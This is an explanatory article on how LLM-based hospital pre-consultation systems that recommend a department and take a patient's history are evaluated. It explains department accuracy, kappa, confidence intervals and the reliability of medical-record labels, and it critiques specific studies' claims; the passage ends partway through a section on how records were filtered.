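# Evaluating medical triage and history-taking by language models: what department accuracy, completion rates and physician ratings show

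## What are triage and history-taking by language model, and how are they tested?

Pre-consultation is the part of a medical visit before the patient sees a doctor. It consists of choosing the hospital department the patient should go to and collecting the medical history the doctor will need. Nurses, receptionists and patients themselves have long done this work, with the help of paper forms. Researchers and hospitals are now building systems that do it with large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation. The system questions the patient in everyday language, recommends a department and drafts the history for the doctor.

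*From Passive to Proactive* (November 2025, revised March 2026) describes one such system, which Yu, He and colleagues built mainly at South China University of Technology. Like many developers in this field, they report three kinds of figure: how often the recommended department matches the one in a past medical record, the share of planned history-taking tasks the system completes, and a score out of 5 from doctors for the written history.

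Chinese health policy favours such tools. According to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025), the National Health Commission and four other authorities want hospitals in the top two tiers of the country's three-tier system to adopt AI widely. The commission's *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, a guide to possible uses of AI in health care, lists recommending a department and taking a history before the doctor does as separate uses. Yu and colleagues combine the two in one system and call the combination pre-consultation.

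### Choosing a department without a referral

In Britain, a general practitioner does most of this work. According to the NHS's *referrals for specialist care*, a specialist will see a patient only with a referral letter, which includes the patient's medical history and anything the specialist should pay attention to. A doctor has therefore chosen the specialty and written a first account of the illness before the patient reaches the hospital.

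In China, by contrast, residents can go straight to any primary care clinic or general hospital, including the specialist departments of the largest hospitals, according to *Primary care functional features and their health impact on patients*, a study of Shanghai's family doctor service. Patients have to name a department when they book, and many are badly placed to choose one. Someone with a stiff, painful neck might reasonably try orthopaedics, neurology or rehabilitation. In *Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a department recommender at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, which has 79 subspecialty departments.

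Nurses in the hospital lobby traditionally directed patients to the right department. With online booking, patients choose a department on their phones before any staff are involved. A wrong choice wastes their time and money and sometimes delays treatment. *The Use of Smartphone-Based Triage* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studied a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou where about 77% of outpatients booked by smartphone. Over six months, the hospital recorded 12,810 registrations in the wrong department, or 0.68% of visits. It then added a symptom guide to the booking app, and in the next six months the count fell to 2,379, or 0.12%. This was a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital, so other changes over the same year may explain part of the fall.

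Department triage, or deciding which department a patient should visit, usually has two levels. The primary department is a broad division such as internal medicine, and the secondary department is a specialty within it, such as neurology. The secondary department is harder to choose, for medical staff as well as patients. Yang and colleagues note that triage nurses, and even general physicians, tend to recommend only a primary department.

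The main argument for automating history-taking is that doctors have little time with each patient. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 67 countries, which found that primary care visits last five minutes or less in countries with half the world's population, and a Chinese study that found visits as short as 4.3 minutes. If the routine questions were answered before the visit, the doctor could, in principle, use that time for something else.

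### Department and urgency

Elsewhere in medicine, "triage" usually means urgency triage, which is deciding how soon a patient needs care, on a scale from emergency to self-care. Suppose one patient has crushing chest pain that began ten minutes ago and another has had an occasional heart flutter for several months. Department triage would assign both to cardiology, but urgency triage would send the first to a resuscitation room and let the second book an appointment for next week.

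Some researchers test urgency assessment and department selection separately. *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* first tests emergency triage and then outpatient department selection, in which ChatGPT had to choose among 33 departments for 264 written patient scenarios. In Yu and colleagues' system, triage consists of choosing a department at each of two levels, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well the system judges urgency.

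The history can still affect urgency. In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang (2026) give the example of a patient who first describes a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. They argue that the triage clinician should learn of the breathlessness without waiting for the interview to end.

### The parts of a written history

The Ministry of Health's *卫生部关于印发《病历书写基本规范》的通知* (2010), which sets out China's rules for medical records, divides the history into sections. Three of them matter here.

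- The chief complaint is the main symptom or sign that brought the patient in, with its duration.
- The history of present illness is a chronological account of how the illness began and developed. It covers the onset, the character of the main symptoms and how they changed, accompanying symptoms, any tests and treatment so far, and general condition such as sleep and appetite. It also records findings, present or absent, that help to tell one diagnosis from another.
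- The past history covers earlier health: previous diseases, infections, vaccinations, operations and injuries, transfusions, and allergies to food or drugs.

The ministry wrote these detailed lists for hospital admission notes. For a first outpatient visit, it requires the same three sections without itemising them, and the doctor must also record the department. Researchers can therefore use old outpatient records to test department triage.

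Filling in these sections takes more than transcription, because the history-taker has to clarify what patients say and ask about what they leave out. A patient who reports feeling dizzy may mean spinning, unsteadiness or faintness, as Sorin and Klang point out, and another may ask for a blood test without mentioning the symptom behind the request. Yang and colleagues found a median of one symptom in patients' spoken descriptions, compared with four in the medical records from their hospital.

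### One consultation, step by step

Yu and colleagues split the questioning into 13 subtasks. Two determine the primary and secondary department, six cover the history of present illness, and five cover the past history. The eleven history subtasks closely follow the ministry's lists. The chief complaint has no subtasks because the system composes it from everything else the patient has said.

Eight "agents" carry out the work, each a language model with its own instructions and one narrow role. Seven of them take part in the conversation. No real person answered the questions in these tests; one of the seven, which Yu and colleagues call the Virtual Patient, replies as if it were the person described in a medical record.

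In one of their published examples, this simulated patient first reports neck and shoulder pain for half a month and difficulty moving. The following happens before the system replies.

1. The Recipient adds the new information to a running draft of the chief complaint, history of present illness and past history.
2. The Triager proposes a primary and a secondary department from the symptoms so far. It runs only until the system has settled the department.
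3. The Monitor gives each unfinished subtask in the current group a score between 0 and 1, and takes a subtask off the list once its score passes 0.85.
4. The Controller selects the most important subtask still on the list.
5. The Prompter combines that subtask with the draft history and writes guidance for the next question.
6. The Inquirer puts the question to the patient.

The first question in the example is whether anything specific happened when the pain started. The simulated patient reports getting up too quickly one night while turning over, feeling a sharp cramp on the right side of the neck, and recovering after ten minutes' rest. The cycle then repeats with a longer draft and, if the answer was informative enough, a shorter list. The next question is about the nature of the pain, and the patient adds spasms in the neck and right shoulder and a stiff left shoulder in the mornings.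 The patient answers no to a question about numbness, dizziness or changes in vision. The last two questions are about past history, and the patient reports no chronic disease and no known allergies.

A consultation ends when the system has completed its subtasks or used 30 rounds of dialogue. For this case, the system wrote a one-line chief complaint, "Neck and shoulder pain with limited mobility for half a month", a paragraph on the present illness and three short sentences of past history. Most of the content is easy to trace to the conversation, but the note includes two details that don't appear in the five published exchanges, that the cramp occurred one day earlier and that the patient had no previous surgery. These may well come from other parts of the dialogue, since Yu and colleagues printed only an excerpt.

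The eighth agent, the Evaluator, is an automatic evaluator, meaning a language model that scores another system's dialogue or notes. It takes no part in the conversation and scores the consultation afterwards, from 0 to 5 on each of seven aspects. Four cover how the interview was conducted, and three cover how closely the written history matches the original record.

In a long conversation, a single model can lose track of what it has already asked, or dwell on one symptom and neglect the rest. This division of labour is meant to prevent that by keeping an explicit list of open subtasks. Yu and colleagues ran the design on a single graphics processor, using three fairly small models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-8B and Phi4-14B) with no further training for the task. A hospital could run models of that size on its own premises and keep patient data in the building.

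### The results and the change in the claims

The test material was 1,372 Chinese medical records covering 9 primary and 35 secondary departments. The headline results were these.

| Measure | Result | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Primary department correct | 87.0% | Match with the department in the record |
| Secondary department correct | 80.5% | Match with the department in the record |
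| Subtasks completed | 98.2% | The Monitor agent |
| Chief complaint | 4.56 out of 5 | 18 physicians |
| History of present illness | 4.48 out of 5 | 18 physicians |
| Past history | 4.69 out of 5 | 18 physicians |

In the abstract of the first version, Yu and colleagues concluded that their framework was "significantly outperforming conventional passive approaches", by which they meant systems that respond to what the patient types without steering the interview. But their experiments did not include any such system from outside the project. They compared two ways of ordering the questions within their own framework. The completion rate was 98.2% when the Controller chose the next subtask and 93.1% when the system followed a fixed sequence. This is evidence that the Controller helps, but it doesn't show whether the system does better than a nurse, a paper form or a rival product.

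Yu and colleagues are more careful in the March 2026 revision. They now say that they have demonstrated feasibility, and they list among the limitations that they made no direct comparison with existing pre-consultation systems or with clinicians working on identical cases. They also call for validation with real patients. The headline figures are the same in both versions, but the experiments support only the later interpretation.

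### Reference standard, reliability and validity

Three ideas from the theory of measurement help in deciding how much a figure of this kind can bear.

A reference standard is the answer counted as correct when scoring a system. For department triage, Yu and colleagues use the record label, meaning the department attached to the past medical record. Any faults in the standard also affect the percentage of correct answers. Some questions have no obvious standard. Sorin and Klang describe a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient's description of the chief complaint disagreed with the physician's in 32.6% of cases. They note that this disagreement does not establish whose description was more appropriate. Scoring a chatbot against the physicians' descriptions could give quite a different result from scoring it against the patients'.

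A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Researchers could repeat a test of this sort by running the same simulated consultation again, since language models often word their questions and answers differently from one run to the next. They could also draw a different sample of cases or show the same notes to different doctors. The result might change little under one kind of repetition but a good deal under another.

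A figure is valid if it measures what the evaluation is meant to find out. A count of the topics raised in an interview could be reliable, with every observer arriving at the same number, without showing whether the patient understood the questions or whether the written answers were true. The same count is a valid measure of whether a system keeps to its question list.

Department accuracy, completion rates and physician ratings can each support a different claim. Department accuracy measures how often the system sends patients to the department given in their records. Whether those were the right departments depends on the records, which Yu and colleagues had first filtered, partly with their own triage model.

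The task-completion rate is evidence about whether the system conducts an orderly interview and covers its planned topics before the rounds run out. This is useful because, as Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, earlier evaluations of history-taking chatbots largely measured diagnostic accuracy or user satisfaction and neglected the completeness and relevance of what the chatbot collected. But the Monitor, which marks each subtask as complete, is part of the system under test, so the rate involves no outside reference standard.

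The physicians' ratings are relevant to a third claim, that doctors find the written history acceptable. Here the judges do come from outside the system. They read the finished note and five sampled turns of dialogue, so their average rating measures professional opinion about a document. Reliability is a pressing concern for this figure because another panel of doctors might rate more harshly or disagree more among themselves.

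In the first version, Yu and colleagues also wrote that hospitals could use the framework to reduce physicians' workload while maintaining the quality of consultations. None of the three figures bears on that claim. Testing it would require a study with real patients and working doctors that recorded how long consultations took and what happened to the patients afterwards.

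## What does a department-accuracy figure measure?

Department accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's first-choice department matches the label. Yu and colleagues report 87.0% accuracy for the primary department, or about 1,194 matches and 178 misses among 1,372 records, and 80.5% for the secondary department, or about 1,104 matches.

These are the scores after four "iteration steps" of refinement. The system matched the primary department in 83.0% of records at the first step, then in 85.6%, 86.4% and 87.0% at the later steps. The last step added only about eight matches, so more steps would probably have helped little.

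The calculation treats all misses alike, although some wrong departments are far more dangerous for the patient than others.

### The margin of error

A different 1,372 records of the same kind would have produced a slightly different percentage. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a proportion p in a sample of n cases is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.870 and n = 1,372, the standard error is 0.91 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 85.2% to 88.8%. For the secondary department, the interval is 78.4% to 82.6%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the accuracy for the whole population of records.

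Sampling error is therefore not a serious worry for the overall figure, but it is the only error that the interval covers. The formula assumes that the records are a random sample of the cases we care about. Yu and colleagues took theirs from a website where users share medical records, and then filtered them, so the interval applies to other records from that site that would pass the same filter. The interval would be no wider if a tenth of the labels were wrong, or if real patients gave vaguer answers than simulated ones. Using a hundred times as many records would shrink the margin to about 0.2 points but would not fix those problems.

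Chance affects results much more in smaller tests. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tested urgency triage for patients with fever in Nigerian primary care, using 200 short written cases. Claude Sonnet answered 135 correctly, or 67.5% (interval 60.8% to 73.7%), and Llama 4 Scout answered 119 correctly, or 59.5% (interval 52.5% to 66.2%).

The models may still differ in accuracy even though the two intervals overlap. Both answered the same 200 cases, so neither had easier patients, and the researchers could use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. It gave a p-value of 0.041, meaning that two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about 4% of the time.

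### Common and rare departments

Internal medicine accounts for 38.4% of Yu and colleagues' records, so a program that always answered "internal medicine" would score 38.4%. If the nine primary departments had been equally common, it would have scored 11%. The more the cases cluster in one department, the less impressive a given accuracy is. Machine-learning researchers call this clustering class imbalance.

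The average also conceals large differences between departments. Yu and colleagues report accuracies from 65.2% in psychiatry to 94.8% in ophthalmology. Their explanation for the high figure, that eye symptoms are distinctive, is plausible. *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital for testing language models, offers some support. In an analysis of nine models across 24 departments, scores for choosing the department exceeded 0.90 where the cases had distinctive anatomical features.

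Most of the misdirected psychiatry patients went to neurology. Yu and colleagues point out that the two specialties see overlapping symptoms and that hospitals divide the work between them differently. Their suggestion that the framework "appropriately captures the ambiguity" of such cases instead of forcing a definite answer is hard to accept, because in about a third of the psychiatry cases the system gave a definite answer that differed from the department in the record. To capture the ambiguity, the system would have had to mark its answer as uncertain or offer both departments.

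A more basic problem is that the 94.8% accuracy for ophthalmology doesn't fit the reported share of cases. Yu and colleagues give ophthalmology as 0.3% of the records, or about four cases, which could only produce an accuracy of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. An accuracy of 94.8% requires at least 58 cases, with 55 correct, which would be 4.2% of the dataset. Even the 8,172 records collected before filtering would include only about 25 ophthalmology cases at a share of 0.3%.

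One of the two published numbers may be a mistake, or the accuracy may combine many repeated runs on the same few patients. Yu and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. Either way, the 94.8% isn't good evidence about eye patients. Even if there were four cases and the system got them all right, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 40%.

### Macro-average and kappa

Researchers have several ways to correct for imbalance. The following invented example has 100 patients and three departments.

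| Department in the record | System chose internal medicine | System chose neurology | System chose psychiatry | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 66 | 3 | 1 | 70 | 94.3% |
| Neurology | 4 | 15 | 1 | 20 | 75.0% |
| Psychiatry | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Total | 71 | 23 | 6 | 100 | 85.0% |

The system is right for 66 + 15 + 4 = 85 patients, so its accuracy is 85%. The macro-average is the mean of the departments' own accuracies, each counted equally:

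macro-average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / K

where K is the number of departments. Here it is (94.3 + 75.0 + 40.0) / 3 = 69.8%. A program that always answered "internal medicine" would have an accuracy of 70% on these patients but a macro-average of only 33.3%.

Overall accuracy can be much higher than the macro-average, which is the average of the departments' separate scores. In another study using past records, Cheng and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 89.6% and a macro-average of 64.9%. But the macro-average gives a department with four patients as much weight as one with five hundred. In Yu and colleagues' dataset, one more error among four eye patients would lower the macro-average by 2.8 percentage points and overall accuracy by less than 0.1. Reports should therefore give the number of cases in each department alongside the macro-average.

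Kappa takes a different approach and subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, which equals the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the system assigned departments at random but named each one as often as it actually did. In the example, pₑ is 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.549, so kappa is (0.850 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) = 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that always answers "internal medicine".

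Yu and colleagues don't report kappa, but their figures limit it to a narrow range. Internal medicine is the largest department, so no other can have more than 38.4% of the records. If the system named each department about as often as it appears in the records, chance agreement would be between 20% and 34%, and kappa between 0.80 and 0.84. Imbalance alone can't explain a kappa that high, so on these records, at least, the system does far more than guess the most common department.

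Weighted kappa is for answers that have an order, such as levels of urgency. It penalises a large disagreement more than a small one:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients with label i and answer j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. The penalty is often the square of the distance between i and j, so an error of one level gets a penalty of 1 and an error of two levels gets a penalty of 4.

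Suppose the three rows and columns of the table stood for "routine", "soon" and "emergency" instead of departments. The observed penalties add up to 21 and the expected ones to 79, so weighted kappa is 1 − 21/79 = 0.73. Now suppose the system had rated the five emergency patients in the middle column as routine instead of soon. Accuracy would still be 85%, and ordinary kappa would fall only from 0.67 to 0.65, but weighted kappa would fall from 0.73 to 0.54.

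Departments have no such order, since neurology isn't "between" internal medicine and psychiatry. A researcher could still invent penalties, such as half a point for the right primary department with the wrong secondary one, but the result would depend on the penalties chosen. For department triage, publishing the full table of labels against answers is simpler and more informative.

### A referral benchmark with human participants

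All of these statistics compare a system with its labels, so they don't show how well a person would have done on the same patients. Yu and colleagues did not make that comparison. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes one as part of a benchmark for outpatient referral in Chinese hospitals.

The benchmark has a static part and an interactive part. For the static part, Liu and colleagues began with 1,000 dialogues between real patients and an AI doctor on an online referral service. GPT-4o tidied the wording, and two physicians checked that each dialogue was realistic, protected the patient's privacy and had the right department. The team discarded dialogues that failed the checks or that the physicians disagreed on, which left 612 across 35 departments. The model under test reads a finished dialogue and names a department.

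The interactive part uses medical records from a public platform. GPT-4o selected 2,000 records that met an expert's criteria for clarity and completeness. Two physicians independently chose a department for each patient from the lists of two real hospitals, one with 45 departments and one with 25. Liu and colleagues kept the 860 records on which the physicians agreed. GPT-4o plays the patient, and the model being tested asks questions and updates its recommendation after each answer.

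More than half of the 2,000 records were excluded at the labelling stage, which affects what every score means. If disagreement was the main reason, two physicians experienced in this work often choose different departments for the same patient. The remaining cases are probably easier than average, for people as well as for models. A comparison between them can still be fair, but the scores are a poor forecast of accuracy at a hospital reception desk, where staff can't set aside the patients they disagree about.

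The table gives a selection of the results. The static figures are averages over four ways of wording the instructions.

| Model | Static dialogues | 45 departments, start → turn 5 | 25 departments, start → turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 65.8% → 73.1% | 71.7% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 62.4% → 67.9% | 72.8% → 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 80.3% | 59.3% → 55.1% | 69.3% → 57.5% |
| Mixtral | 64.7% | 45.0% → 21.5% | 65.1% → 30.5% |
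| BERT classifier | 76.0% | – | – |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The top scores in the static column differ only slightly. Liu and colleagues report a score of 78.8% for GPT-5 with the plainest instructions, plus or minus 0.5, but that margin describes the variation over five runs on the same 612 dialogues. The sampling error for 612 cases is about 3.2 points in each direction, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3 are too close to rank without a paired test.

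BERT is an older and much smaller kind of language model, which researchers can train to sort texts into categories but which can't conduct an interview. It scored 76.0%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that large models offer little advantage when the dialogue is already complete. But BERT had trained on other dialogues from the same collection, and its score comes from a held-out set of about 122. On that set, BERT scored 75.8% after training on 400 examples, and GPT-4o scored 75.4% with 400 examples to draw on. With 50 examples, BERT scored 8.1% and GPT-4o 75.6%. So BERT can match GPT-4o if the hospital has a few hundred labelled dialogues. This finding needs some caution, because the published sizes of the training, validation and test sets (490, 61 and 122) add up to 673, more than the 612 dialogues in the collection, so some dialogues may have appeared in more than one set.

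Liu and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the departments' F1 scores, which counts every department equally, as the macro-average does. A department's F1 combines the share of its own patients that the system sends there with the share of patients sent there who belong there. In the invented table above, the system sent psychiatry 4 of its 10 patients, and 4 of the 6 people it sent to psychiatry belonged there, which gives an F1 of 0.50. GPT-4o has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 44%, and OpenAI's o1 has 78% and 57%. Both models do much worse in the rarer departments, although some of the gap must be noise because the 612 dialogues are spread unevenly over 35 departments.

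### Do more questions help?

In the interactive setting, GPT-5's accuracy rose by seven to ten points over five turns, and GPT-4o's rose by four to six. DeepSeek-v3 became less accurate as the conversation went on, and Mixtral lost more than half of its initial accuracy. The instructions required models to copy a department name exactly from the list, so badly formed answers, rather than worse judgement, may explain some of the losses.

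In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write that language models "consistently outperform" traditional classifiers in interactive settings. The interactive test didn't include BERT, because BERT can't ask questions. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the stronger models can use a conversation to improve their recommendation.

To see why some models benefit, Liu and colleagues tracked each model's uncertainty with a measure called entropy:

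H = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

where p(d) is the weight that the model gives to department d. Entropy is high when the weight is spread over many departments and zero when it all rests on one. If good questioning were simply a matter of narrowing the options, falling entropy and rising accuracy would go together. They often didn't. With the 45-department list, GPT-3.5's entropy fell from 3.64 to 2.71 over five turns while its accuracy slipped from 49.7% to 46.8%. It was becoming more confident without becoming more correct. The useful questions were those that separated the right department from its close rivals.

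### Human scores on the same cases

Six people took part in Liu and colleagues' benchmark: two chief physicians, two senior nurses and two people without medical training. In the main results for the static dialogues, the doctors scored 87.2%, the nurses 85.1% and the laypeople 55.2%. Taken at face value, GPT-5's score of about 80% is far better than that of a patient choosing a department alone and somewhat worse than that of a triage nurse. This comparison is much more useful to a hospital than the 80% figure alone.

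The human scores are questionable. An appendix gives both doctors 85.1%, the two nurses 85.1% and 89.4%, and the two laypeople 63.8% and 76.6%. The averages are 85.1% for the doctors and 87.2% for the nurses, so the main table seems to have swapped the two professions. The laypeople average 70.2%, not the reported 55.2%. Liu and colleagues say that each person judged 31 dialogues, but 85.1% of 31 isn't a whole number. All the individual scores in the appendix correspond to whole numbers out of 47.

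Whichever number is right, the sample is small. Someone who gets 27 of 31 dialogues right scores 87.1%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 95%. GPT-5's score is well inside that range. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best models are "far behind professional nurses and doctors". The data are consistent with such a gap, but also with no gap. In the headline comparison, the people also judged only a few dozen dialogues while the models judged all 612, so the people may have had an easier or harder selection.

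In the interactive test, the doctors averaged 82.1%, the nurses 69.1% and the laypeople 37.1%, on about 30 cases each. One of the two nurses scored 64% and spent about a minute on each case, while the other scored 74% and spent more than four minutes. A baseline from two nurses depends heavily on who they are and how much time they take.

*ALLMTS* (2026), a paper on telephone triage from the company Vstorm and Wrocław University of Science and Technology, has a tidier comparison, though of urgency rather than department. Five nurses and the system judged the same 50 scenarios. The system chose the correct level of care in 98% of them and the nurses in 94.4%. The difference is about two scenarios, and the researchers sensibly describe the system as on a par with the nurses. Without the nurses' score, a reader couldn't tell whether 98% was remarkable or the scenarios were easy.

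### Different hospitals, different department lists

Liu and colleagues compared two hospitals, keeping the patients, the models and the physicians who wrote the labels the same and changing only the department list. After five turns, GPT-5 scores 73.1% with 45 departments and 81.6% with 25. A reader who saw these figures in separate papers might conclude that the second paper described a better system.

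The department lists show why choosing a department is harder at the larger hospital. It has separate clinics for spine surgery, joint surgery, trauma orthopaedics and pain, while the smaller hospital has a single orthopaedic clinic and a clinic for neck, back and leg pain. A patient with a stiff, painful neck clearly belongs in the neck, back and leg pain clinic at the smaller hospital, but could reasonably go to at least three clinics at the larger one.

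In a repeat of the experiment with a different simulated patient, most models instead scored higher at the 45-department hospital. GPT-4o reached 76.2% there and 69.5% at the other. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the column headings, since Liu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as broadly consistent. If the headings are right, changing the simulated patient can change which hospital looks harder.

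The same caution applies to comparisons with Yu and colleagues' 87.0%. *MedChain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, uses 12,163 cases from the same website as Yu and colleagues' records. GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right first-level department in only 54% to 57% of its test cases. The 30-point gap can't be credited to Yu and colleagues' agents, because the models in *MedChain* had to choose among 19 first-level departments instead of 9, using only the chief complaint and basic details, before asking any questions. The two teams also filtered the records differently.

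Kappa corrects for lucky guesses, which are less likely with 45 departments than with 25, but not for how hard the departments are to tell apart. Spine surgery and joint surgery, for example, are harder to tell apart than orthopaedics and dermatology. To compare two systems fairly, researchers have to run both on the same patients with the same list of departments.

### More than one acceptable department

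Ordinary accuracy is calculated as if each patient had one correct department, but many do not, as the physicians' disagreements suggest. Liu and colleagues excluded such patients, while other researchers keep them and change the scoring.

The *MedChain* benchmark lets a model name several of its 156 second-level departments. The score is the number of departments that appear in both the answer and the label, divided by the number that appear in either. If the label is neurology and rehabilitation, the answer "neurology" scores 1/2. The answer "neurology and orthopaedics" scores 1/3, because the wrong department raises the combined total to three. The three models above averaged between 0.29 and 0.31. These averages measure overlap rather than the share of cases a model got right, so they can't be compared with Yu and colleagues' 80.5% for secondary departments.

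A more common solution is to let the system suggest three departments and count a success if any of them is right. Yang and colleagues did this with their recommender for Xinhua Hospital, a BERT-based system that predates current language-model agents. They had 395,790 records covering 79 departments and set aside 3,957 for testing. Since patients mention fewer symptoms than doctors write down, the team also made versions of the records with symptoms deleted at random. They trained and tested the model on both versions.

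| Trained on | Tested on | First choice correct | Correct department in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | Full records | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| Full records | Shortened records | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Shortened records | Full records | 72.0% | 87.1% |
| Shortened records | Shortened records | 75.8% | 89.5% |

One project therefore yields accuracies from 72% to 98%. Yang and colleagues give 0.8945 in the abstract without mentioning that this is the top-three accuracy of the model trained and tested on shortened records. Its first-choice accuracy in the same test is 75.8%. Top-three accuracy is relevant when a patient picks from three suggestions on a phone, but only if the patient can recognise the right one. Only the first choice matters when a system books the appointment itself or, like Yu and colleagues' system, gives a single recommendation. Strangely, the model trained on full records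 did better even on the shortened ones, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why they emphasised the other model.

They then compared the system with triage nurses on 306 patients at the hospital. Two general practitioners judged the recommendations without knowing whose they were, and a third settled disagreements. The nurses' first recommendation was right for 92.1% of patients and the system's for 90.5%. The nurses were more accurate with children (96.2% against 91.7%), while the system was slightly more accurate with adults (89.2% against 87.8%).

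The system's first choice was scored as correct in 75.8% of cases in the laboratory and 90.5% in the clinic, but the clinic scoring was more lenient. There, the general practitioners named only main departments, and a subspecialty counted as correct if it belonged to the right main department. If a child needed paediatric cardiology and the system chose paediatric neurology, the answer could be marked correct. The 90.5% is therefore closer to a primary-department figure, and the 75.8% to a secondary-department one. The inputs also differed between the nurses, who talked to the patients, and the system, which received a rephrased version of the patients' complaints.

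Yang and colleagues also looked for an effect on bookings. In the five weeks after the launch in late 2022, patients cancelled 3.53% of registrations, compared with 3.83% in the same weeks of 2021. That is about 1,300 fewer cancellations than at the 2021 rate. But only 3,590 people used the system in January 2023. Unless use was much heavier at the launch, the system would have had to prevent a cancellation for about one user in three to account for the whole drop, so most of the drop probably had other causes.

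Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, also asked each model to name three specialties, in this case the three most likely to handle the patient. The 2,000 emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records. They tested three models from Anthropic's Claude family, plus a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look up medical abstracts. Given only symptoms and personal details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had at least one suggestion right in 88.1% of cases.

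Gaber and colleagues also calculated a stricter "matched" score of 78.3%. They divided the number of correct suggestions by the length of the label or the model's answer, whichever was shorter. If the label is cardiology alone and the model suggests cardiology, general medicine and electrophysiology, the case gets full marks. If the label contains two specialties and the model finds one, the score is half. Even the stricter score is more generous than first-choice accuracy, so the 78.3% can't be ranked against Yu and colleagues' 80.5% or Yang and colleagues' 75.8%.

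MIMIC-IV doesn't record which specialist a patient should see, so Gaber and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet create the labels by inferring specialties from the discharge diagnoses. The same model then scored highest on the test, but all four systems scored between 77.1% and 78.3%, so there is no sign that it gained a large advantage from being tested against its own labels. However, all four were Claude models and may share the same tendencies. An outside model or a group of clinicians could have scored quite differently.

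Four clinicians checked a subset of these labels. On average, they rated 81.5% correct and 97.0% at least acceptable. The difference roughly measures how often a specialty is defensible but not the best choice. The clinicians worked in pairs, and both members of a pair reviewed the same labels. In one pair, one clinician rated 94% correct and the other 82%. In the other pair, the figures were 82% and 69%. A difference of a few points between two triage systems is small compared with these gaps of 12 and 13 points.

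## Can an old medical record supply the right answer?

Yu and colleagues use the department labels in medical records from iiyi.com as the correct answers. The Chinese website has operated for more than 20 years and holds records from many hospitals. A label is evidence of which department a patient ended up in, but it doesn't prove that the department was the best one to visit first.

Suppose a cardiologist sees a patient with chest pain, finds a healthy heart and refers the patient to a gastroenterologist, who diagnoses acid reflux. If the gastroenterologist writes up the case, the label will be gastroenterology. A system that recommended cardiology would be marked wrong, although most doctors would want to rule out heart disease first. And if a patient books the wrong clinic but the doctor there treats them anyway, the record will name the wrong clinic.

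Yu and colleagues describe the label as "the original triage decision". In *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report testing a related system on records from the same website and write that licensed physicians determined the departments. Neither team explains whether the label is the department the patient first visited, the one that treated them, or a category that someone chose when uploading the case.

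Some labels on the site are wrong. Liu and colleagues, whose *MedChain* benchmark also draws on iiyi.com, printed one case in full. It is tagged paediatrics and paediatric immunology, and the patient's age is listed as eight. But the patient has regular periods, an intrauterine device and uterine fibroids, and surgeons removed part of her uterus. She is almost certainly an adult whose age someone mistyped, and that error may have led to the wrong department tags. Scoring against these tags would reward a system for relying on the stated age rather than choosing gynaecology.

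The *MedChain* team had five senior physicians review a random sample of 6,000 cases, and they passed 94.7% of them. The physicians answered six yes-or-no questions about each case, covering how common the disease was, clinical relevance, the history, the diagnostic procedures, the diagnosis and the treatment. None of the questions was about the department. *medIKAL* (2024), a paper on automated diagnosis, uses another dataset from the same website, and the specialists who checked a sample of it also concentrated on the diagnoses. Several research groups have reused these records, but checking the diagnoses tells us little about whether the department labels are right.

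### A history written after the patient arrived

The wording of the rest of the record can reveal the department, because a doctor wrote the history after the patient had arrived there. A neurologist's note on a headache might mention normal vision and no weakness in the limbs, while an ear, nose and throat specialist's note on the same headache might describe a blocked nose and tender sinuses. A model could guess the department from what the doctor evidently asked about. The simulated patient answers from this note, so the clues can also enter the conversation.

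The history of present illness also covers earlier tests and treatment, which adds to the problem because a patient with a scan result is much easier to direct than one with only a symptom. In the *MedChain* case, the chief complaint was nearly a year of constipation, with weight loss, so a gastroenterologist would have been a sensible first choice. The scans and the pathology report pointed to the ovary and uterus.

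### From 8,172 records to 1,372

Yu and colleagues used a program to copy 8,172 records from the website, all from the previous five years. They then filtered the records in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers removed records with empty fields, obvious data-entry errors, an unusually short history of present illness, or suspiciously similar entries for present illness and past history. This left 2,263 records, 28% of the original collection. Such cleaning is reasonable, but it favours patients whose doctors wrote thorough notes. A simulated patient needs a detailed note to answer questions from, while a real patient with a vague complaint may still need to be directed to a department.

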